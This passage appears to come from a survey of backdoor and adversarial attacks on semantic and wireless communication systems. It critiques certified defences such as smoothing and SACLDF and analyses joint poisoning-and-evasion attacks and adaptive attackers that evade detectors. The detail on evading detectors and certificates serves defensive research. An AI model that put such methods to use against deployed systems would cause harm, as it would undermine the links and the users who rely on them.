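### A bound on each pixel

Yang and colleagues state two guarantees. One limits how far a trigger can change any pixel of the averaged output:

‖S(x) − S(x′)‖∞ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₂, with L = √(2/(πσ²))

The left side of the inequality is the largest change in any output value, and the right side depends on the norm of the trigger. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) derives the same constant for σ = 1. When f is averaged over the noise, its slope in any direction is the average of f times the noise in that direction, divided by σ². Since f is at most 1, the slope cannot exceed the average absolute value of that noise divided by σ², which is √(2/π)/σ.

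The following figures are calculated from the published formulas; Yang and colleagues do not report them. At σ = 0.25, L is about 3.19, so a trigger with a norm of 0.1 can change each output pixel by at most 0.32. Because pixels range from 0 to 1, the bound no longer limits the change once the norm exceeds 0.31. The CIFAR-10 trigger in the example above has a norm of 1.11, more than three times that threshold.

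A sharper result in the same paper by Salman and colleagues tightens the bound, but not enough to make it useful. A trigger of norm d can move a smoothed pixel value s only within the range from Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ). At a norm of 0.31, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 could end up anywhere from 0.11 to 0.89, and at 1.11 it could become almost pure black or white.

### The guarantee of successful defence

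The other guarantee uses a vote. For each noisy copy, a test checks whether the output resembles one of the attacker's four target pictures. If p₀ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the clean image passes as harmless, most copies of the triggered image will also pass, provided the trigger's norm is at most

R = σΦ⁻¹(p₀)

At σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.58 for p₀ = 0.99 and 0.77 for p₀ = 0.999. Neither radius covers a trigger of norm 1.11, which would require a p₀ of about 0.999995. The defender would need about 1.5 million copies, all passing, to establish that value at the same confidence as before.

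If SemBugger's pattern had a norm of 1.11 at full strength, the four strengths would have norms of 0.28, 0.55, 0.83 and 1.11, and both radii would cover only the two weakest. Yang and colleagues describe the trigger's visibility by SSIM and do not give its norm, so we cannot tell from the published figures how many of their triggers lie inside the radius. They report certified accuracy only in a supplement. The fall in attack success to below 1 per cent was measured on one attack. For triggers outside the radius, the theorem does not explain this result or guarantee it for another attack.

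Even inside the radius, the receiver may not get the right image. If 60 per cent of the copies produce the true image and 40 per cent produce the attacker's target, the defence counts as successful, but the averaged output is a blend of the two. An unrecognisable blur would also count as a success. The test compares outputs with the attacker's target images, which a real defender does not have, so the defender could average the outputs but could not calculate p₀ or the radius for a given image.

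The guarantee also covers only changes to the source image. The shared-channel waveform of Sagduyu and colleagues and the channel triggers of Wan and colleagues act after the transmitter has added its noise, so a radius measured at the source does not cover them.

### The sign in the success threshold

The measured success rates and p₀ both depend on the doubtful success threshold from SemBugger's evaluation, which Yang and colleagues print as three standard deviations below the mean SSIM. With that threshold, an effective defence would have a measured attack success rate near 100 per cent rather than below 1 per cent. The theorem would also fail, because p₀ would be close to zero rather than above one half. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be consistent with both the measured rates and the theorem.

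Even with the plus sign, if the SSIM values were normally distributed, about 0.13 per cent of ordinary outputs would exceed the threshold for a given target, and up to 0.54 per cent would exceed it for at least one of four targets. Some of the attacks counted as surviving the defence may therefore be false alarms.

### The price in bandwidth

A modulation classifier makes its noisy copies at the receiver from one received signal. But semantic smoothing adds noise before the encoder, so the transmitter must send every copy, and n copies take n times the bandwidth. At the compression ratio of 1/4 that Yang and colleagues use, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values becomes 768 transmitted numbers. Five copies would require more numbers than the original image contains, and the 688 copies needed to establish a p₀ of 0.99 would require about 528,000.

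Yang and colleagues do not state in the main paper how many copies they sent. They report a processing time of 0.94 to 2.16 milliseconds per image and write that the defence only adds noise. This suggests they sent a single copy. If so, the receiver computes neither an average nor a vote, and neither guarantee applies to the picture it outputs.

The small PSNR losses suggest that the receiver averages many noisy copies. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a mean squared error of 0.0625, which corresponds to a PSNR of 12 dB. In the JSCC system on CIFAR-10, the reported drop from 31.15 to 30.94 dB means that the mean squared error rose by only 0.000038. If the network passed all the noise through, the receiver would have to average about 1,600 copies to keep the added error this small. If the network removed 99 per cent of the noise power, the receiver would still need about 16 copies, and using only one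 would lower the PSNR by 2.6 dB. Yang and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of copies and the PSNR for each.

### Certificates for a whole radio link

Zhang, Liang and colleagues observe that the assumptions behind smoothing and Lipschitz bounds rarely hold across an entire wireless system. Retransmissions and transmission rate changes alter the function f during operation, so a radius calculated for one setting may not apply to the next. The researchers propose certifying ranges of quantities that engineers already measure, such as SNR or the distance of received samples from their ideal positions.

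*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) estimates the directions in which similar data vary and shapes the noise to fit them, so the guaranteed distance differs by direction. In tests on images and on combined image and text models, this gave stronger guarantees for meaningful changes than equal noise in all directions. A faint trigger need not follow the estimated directions, so the gain might not extend to backdoors.

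*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024), a method for image classifiers, could avoid the extra bandwidth. It limits the Lipschitz constant of a network's first half and adds noise only before the second half. In a semantic link, the encoder could be the first half and the decoder the second, so the transmitter would send the image once and the receiver would make the noisy copies. If the encoder and channel together at most doubled any change to the image, a radius of 1 at the receiver would guarantee a radius of 0.5 at the camera. The receiver's radius would also cover waveforms of up to size 1 added in the air. The operator would have to train the encoder under the Lipschitz limit, so the method would not help someone who buys a finished system.

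## Defending against combined and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually test a defence against one attack at a time, and usually one that was not designed to evade it. But an attacker can combine several attacks in one campaign, for example by poisoning a shared database while also disturbing signals. An attacker who supplies a model can poison it so that a much smaller disturbance will fool it later. An attacker who knows how a defence works can also design the attack to get past it.

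### Several attacks on one link

Tahenni, Ouameur and colleagues (2026), in *AI driven semantic protocol attacks on 6G*, simulated a campaign against a semantic link that carries speech. Besides its encoder and decoder, the link has a knowledge graph, which is a shared store of simple facts such as "a pedestrian is an obstacle", and a routing program that learns from rewards. The attacker uses three methods:

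- Context injection changes each input value by up to 0.05 before encoding, with PGD choosing the changes.
- Ontology poisoning puts false facts into the knowledge graph, up to 15 per cent of the total.
- Reward manipulation adds random noise to the routing program's rewards.

Their defence, SACLDF, has four parts:

1. A detector measures how many standard deviations a packet lies from normal in signal quality (z₁), in the distribution of its features (z₂) and in its meaning (z₃). It flags the packet if 0.4·z₁ + 0.3·z₂ + 0.3·z₃ exceeds 2.5. Values of 4, 3 and 1, for instance, give 2.8.
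2. An autoencoder rebuilds the packet. Its training is meant to stop it from enlarging any change in its input by more than a factor of 1.2.
3. A graph filter deletes facts with low confidence scores, then uses a neural network to find facts that do not fit the structure of the graph.
4. A reward limiter clips every reward to between −0.2 and 0.2 and lowers a trust score when it suspects an attack.

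The table gives results for a fading channel. PESQ is a standard score for speech quality, with a maximum of 4.5.

| Configuration | Bit error rate | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.000039 | 3.9 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.0038 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.00091 | 2.1 |
| Detector and autoencoder | 0.00038 | 2.8 |
| Detector, autoencoder and graph filter | 0.00012 | 3.0 |
| All four parts | 0.000041 | 3.2 |

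Tahenni and colleagues conclude that the four parts reinforce each other, because the reward limiter divides the error rate by 2.9 when added last but by only 1.4 when used alone. However, it removes 0.0010 from the error rate when used alone and only 0.00008 when added last. The results therefore suggest reinforcement when expressed as ratios and overlap when expressed as differences. The researchers also say that all four parts are necessary, but they report only one of the four possible three-part combinations, the one without the reward limiter.

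The bit error rates are hard to interpret. Context injection happens before encoding, so it should change the bits the transmitter sends, not the number received incorrectly. The researchers may have compared the received bits with those for the undisturbed speech. The detector would also be difficult to build as described, because PESQ compares received speech with the original, which a receiver does not have.

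The paper says in one account that unflagged packets go straight to the decoder, and in another that the autoencoder also rebuilds attacks the detector misses. The measured results fit the second account better. The detector misses 3.8 per cent of attacks, and if those packets had the full undefended error rate, they alone would raise the average error rate to 0.00014, more than three times the reported figure. If the autoencoder does process every packet, the detector does not save the processing time it was supposed to save.

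### A certificate for a different attack

SACLDF comes with a guarantee that PESQ stays at or above 3.098. If the autoencoder enlarges changes by at most 1.2, a disturbance with a norm of 0.05 changes its output by at most 0.06. The researchers estimate that PESQ falls by 1.7 for each unit of change, which gives

3.2 − 1.7 × 1.2 × 0.05 = 3.098

The guarantee covers only disturbances whose overall norm is at most 0.05, whereas the simulated attacker may change every value by up to 0.05. For one second of speech with 16,000 samples, such a disturbance can have a norm of 6.3, or 126 times the limit. Under the formula, PESQ could then fall by 13 points, which is more than its entire range. Tahenni and colleagues acknowledge that the two limits differ.

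Two of the constants are also too weakly supported for a guarantee. The 1.7 comes from a regression on test recordings, so it describes the typical loss, not the worst. The factor of 1.2 is based on a measured value of 1.18 over 10,000 samples, and other inputs could produce a higher one. The measured value also contradicts the proof's assumption that no layer enlarges a change, which would keep the value at or below 1.

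### Poisoning that prepares for evasion

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who supplies a poisoned image classifier and later disturbs its inputs. The attacker chooses the input x and the weights θ together, to minimise

ℓ(x, t; θ) + λ·ℓ_f(x) + ν·ℓ_s(θ)

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident that x belongs to the attacker's class t. The fidelity loss ℓ_f measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and the specificity loss ℓ_s measures how often the poisoned model disagrees with a clean one on other inputs. The weights λ and ν set the importance of each kind of concealment.

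The algorithm alternates between two steps, usually for fewer than 20 rounds:

1. With the model fixed, it improves the disturbance by PGD.
2. With the disturbed input fixed, it retrains the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of that input.

Combining poisoning with evasion helps the attacker for a geometric reason. With evasion alone, the attacker has to push the input all the way across the decision boundary. With poisoning alone, the attacker has to bend the boundary outwards until it encloses the input, which also mislabels every other input inside the bulge. If the attacker also moves the input a little way towards the boundary, a shallower bulge is enough. In many dimensions, the volume of a bulge shrinks much faster than its height. For a shallow spherical bulge in 50 dimensions, reducing the height by 5 per cent removes about 73 per cent of the volume.

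The measured effect was smaller but still considerable. On traffic signs, the combined attack used 5 per cent of the disturbance that pure evasion needed and caused about 48 per cent less accuracy loss than pure poisoning, which lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. The gain in attack strength matters more in practice. On images of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited the combined attack to a fifth of the disturbance that pure evasion needed and a fifth of the accuracy loss that pure poisoning caused. The model's confidence in the attacker's chosen class was about 0.25 with the disturbance alone, 0.4 with poisoning alone and above 0.8 with both.

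The attacker can also shift evidence of the attack between the model and the input. On a subset of ImageNet, as the input disturbance grew from zero to 35 per cent of what pure evasion needed, an input detector's success rose from 17 to 53 per cent, while the success of a detector that examined the model's decision boundary fell from 63 to 44 per cent. If a defender used only one of these detectors, the attacker could easily adjust the disturbance to make detection less likely.

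### Retraining and evasion in wireless networks

In a radio system, the attacker would supply the receiver's network and later transmit the disturbance through a channel that rotates and weakens it. The poisoned model would therefore have to respond to many versions of the disturbance, which should make its bulge larger and easier to detect. Nobody appears to have tested the joint method on a radio receiver.

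*Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) comes closest to studying a combined attack. It targets receivers that keep learning during use and describes its attack as a combination of evasion and data poisoning. The attacker designs the disturbance on a substitute model, without access to the receiver's network. Because the receiver learns from the signals it receives, the disturbance can corrupt later decisions as well as current ones.

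However, an effective evasion attack does not automatically poison a model that trains on the altered traffic. In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil attacked models that predict how much capacity a mobile cell will need. At each interval, the attacker estimates future traffic, queries the model, and adds or removes a fixed amount of traffic, whichever does more harm. In tests on records from Milan, changes equal to 10 per cent of peak traffic raised the share of forecasts that provided too little capacity from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent.

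Miermont and colleagues then trained new models on the attacked data and tested them on clean data. The original models had an average forecasting cost of 0.13. When each change was 20 per cent of peak traffic, the cost rose by 0.25 if the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, but by only 0.01 if the attacker had known the future traffic exactly. The researchers suggest that well-aimed changes follow a regular pattern that a model can learn without forgetting how normal traffic behaves.

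This means an operator cannot use the damage an attack did at the time to judge the risk of retraining. It does not contradict Pang and colleagues, whose attacker plans both stages together. The forecasting experiment did not test whether the retrained models were easier to attack again.

### Attackers who know the defence

Tahenni and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows SACLDF's thresholds and looks for the most harmful disturbance that keeps the detector's score at or below 2.2, under the alarm threshold of 2.5. The detection rate fell from 96.2 to 81.4 per cent, and PESQ fell from 3.2 to 2.9, below the claimed guaranteed minimum.

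The 81.4 per cent detection rate is surprising because the detector would have flagged none of these packets if the search had met its condition. Either the search usually failed or the channel raised the scores afterwards. A better search, or one that allowed for the channel, might evade the detector much more often. The result therefore applies only to one weak adaptive attack and does not set a lower limit on SACLDF's detection rate.

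In a separate test, the attacker gave false facts a confidence score of 0.87, just above the graph filter's cut-off of 0.85. The filter still caught 79.3 per cent of them. The graph has 48,200 facts, so if 15 per cent were false, the filter would miss about 1,500. The researchers report no test in which one attacker adapts to the detector, the graph filter and the reward limiter together.

Yang and colleagues tested semantic smoothing only against their own attack, SemBugger, which they did not redesign to survive the noise. An attacker who controls training could add the same noise to the triggered images, so that the link learns to recognise the trigger despite the noise. A calculation suggests that this is feasible. A fixed trigger that changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.02 has a norm of 1.11. Noise with σ = 0.25 spreads over all 3,072 directions, and its standard deviation along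 the trigger's direction is only 0.25, so the trigger shifts the image by 4.4 standard deviations in that direction.

A network could detect such a shift in most noisy copies if ordinary images varied little in that direction. Distinguishing SemBugger's four trigger strengths would be harder, because neighbouring strengths would be only 1.1 standard deviations apart. Smoothing might therefore limit the attacker to one false image without removing the backdoor, but this is an inference that needs to be tested experimentally.

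### Two detectors in series

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors check the same signals and miss 18.6 and 20.7 per cent of attacks, the rates for SACLDF's detector and graph filter under adaptive attack. Suppose also that each gives a false alarm on 3.8 per cent of clean signals, which is the published rate for the detector and an assumption for the graph filter.

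The operator can block a signal if either detector flags it, or only if both do. If the detectors' errors are fully correlated, the weaker detector misses every attack that the better one misses, and both give false alarms on the same clean signals.

| Rule | Errors | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | Independent | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Block if either flags | Fully correlated | 18.6% | 3.8% |
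| Block only if both flag | Independent | 35.4% | 0.14% |
| Block only if both flag | Fully correlated | 20.7% | 3.8% |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, blocking whenever either one raises an alarm cuts the miss rate to 0.186 × 0.207, or 3.9 per cent. The second detector adds nothing under this rule if the errors are fully correlated. Real detectors will usually be somewhere between these cases, and an attacker who designs signals to evade both will make their errors more correlated.

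Pang and colleagues optimised a backdoor in image classifiers to evade both Neural Cleanse and STRIP, then combined the two defences into one detector. The combined detector's F1 score was higher than STRIP's by less than 0.2. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

Tahenni and colleagues state that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks get past both their detector and their graph filter. Their figures give this result only if the detector misses 3.8 per cent of attacks, the rate for an attacker who does not know the defence, and the filter misses 20.7 per cent of those, the rate for an attacker who does. If both rates are for an attacker who knows the defence, 3.9 per cent of attacks get past both, even if the errors are independent. The filter checks facts in the graph, so it could not catch a disturbed speech packet.

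### Defences that work against each other

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier reviews of semantic security offer little insight into how defences combine. This matters because, as Weng and colleagues found for image classifiers in 2020, adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. One plausible reason is that a model trained to ignore faint patterns relies more on strong ones, such as a bright patch.

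Experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022 qualify this finding. Adversarial training with shifted pixels almost removed a patch backdoor, but training with changed colour values did not.

Adversarial training can also make an already poisoned model look more robust than it is. Pang and colleagues used it to try to clean their jointly optimised models. On skin lesions, ordinary PGD then succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, but the attacker's prepared inputs still succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time, with a disturbance limit 30 times smaller.

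More directly, smoothing could itself activate a noise-triggered backdoor. In one system that Wan and colleagues attacked, the signal power is 1, the normal noise power is 0.01, and the backdoor responds to a noise power of 1. If the receiver adds Gaussian noise with a power of 0.99 before decoding, the total noise power equals the trigger level. The decoder cannot distinguish the defender's noise from the channel's, because the sum of two independent Gaussian noises is also Gaussian.

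A defender might choose that much noise. An image in this system takes up 512 complex samples. To certify a decision against disturbances with 1 per cent of the signal's power, when 10,000 noisy copies all agree, the receiver has to add noise about as strong as the signal. It would then decode every copy as the attacker's picture. A classifier applied to the outputs would give them all the same label, and the defender would calculate a large certified radius for the wrong answer.

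The claim that smoothing would activate the backdoor is an inference, because nobody has reported running the two together. The closest test, noise titration, used noise without a transmitted signal. However, Wan and colleagues included the signal in their attack experiments, and channel noise of the right strength activated the backdoor.

Weaker smoothing might not have this effect. With σ = 0.25 for each I and Q value, the total noise power in this system would be 0.135, or an SNR of 8.7 dB. The published results do not show whether this backdoor, trained at 0 dB, would activate at that SNR. A backdoor trained at −15 dB would need far more noise. Adding noise to the source image, as in semantic smoothing, should neither activate nor remove a channel trigger, because the transmitter rescales the encoded signal to its usual power and the channel noise stays the same.

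### Which defences have faced which attacks

The table covers experiments on radio signals and semantic links. "Tested" means someone ran an experiment, whether or not the defence worked. "Argued" means the expected result rests only on reasoning about the method, and "untested" means there is no known experiment or detailed argument. A dash marks defences that look for planted behaviour and so do not apply to evasion.

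| Defence | Evasion | Trigger in source image | Trigger in radio signal | Trigger in channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by activations or latent vectors | — | Tested | Tested; one trigger evaded it | Argued to fail |
| Searching for the trigger | — | Tested on one example | Tested; two triggers evaded it | Argued to fail |
| Pruning | Untested | Tested; partial recovery on digits | Tested; little effect | Tested for small weights, failed; argued to fail for inactive neurons |
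| Noise titration | — | Untested | Untested | Tested for noise; argued to fail for fading |
| Unlearning listed samples | — | Untested | Tested; blocks signals without recovering them | Untested |
| Training on simulated attacks | Tested | Untested | Tested, perhaps with the attacker's own waveform | Untested |
| Smoothing with noise | Tested | Tested | Untested | Argued to activate some noise triggers |
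| Checking inputs or output confidence | Tested | Untested | Tested; two triggers evaded it | Argued to fail |

Channel triggers have the weakest defense coverage. Noise titration is the only defense in the table with a successful test against them, and it detects a backdoor but does not remove it. Wan and colleagues list unlearning methods designed for channel triggers as future work.

Some of the table's untested cells have encouraging results from image classification. For example, training on pasted patches weakened image backdoors considerably, but a semantic link also has to reconstruct the image after compression and noise. No defence in the table is known to have been tested against jointly optimised poisoning and evasion on a radio link.

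### How realistic the tests are

Many of the semantic communication experiments use small images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the results do not always carry over to larger images. Wan and colleagues planted the same kind of noise trigger in systems for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The backdoored CIFAR-10 system reconstructed ordinary images slightly better than a clean one, but on ImageNet the backdoor reduced reconstruction quality by 1.74 dB, or about 49 per cent more squared error. Tests on small images can therefore make a backdoor seem better hidden than it would be in a realistic system.

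The same researchers often design both the attack and the defence, as with SemBugger and semantic smoothing, BASS and its pruning method, CT-BA and noise titration, the shared-channel waveform and its defence updates, and SACLDF and its three attacks. They know which trigger to expect and can choose settings that suit it. Researchers who mainly present an attack have an incentive to show standard defences failing, because that makes the attack look stronger. Salmi and Bogucka's tests of Neural Cleanse and STRIP are an example. Independent teams have rarely repeated either kind of experiment.

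Adaptive attackers are also rare in these studies. SACLDF's tests include a weak one, and Peng and colleagues trained their poisoning policies to avoid detection. Wan and colleagues describe how an attacker could evade noise titration but do not test this.

None of the defences in the table appears to have a published over-the-air trial. Miermont and colleagues used traffic records from real networks but simulated the attack and the attacker's forecasts. Tahenni and colleagues ran their link in MATLAB and left hardware tests for later. They measured a delay of 4.7 milliseconds for SACLDF on a desktop graphics card and estimate 21.5 milliseconds on a phone chip, well over their limit of 5 milliseconds.

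Even a change of simulated channel can weaken a defence. With SACLDF, the bit error rate under attack was between 1.05 and 9.2 times its normal value on the three simulated channels used in training, but 22 times on a type of fading that its autoencoder and graph filter were not trained on. This test did not include timing errors, hardware distortion or interference from other users, which a real radio link would add.
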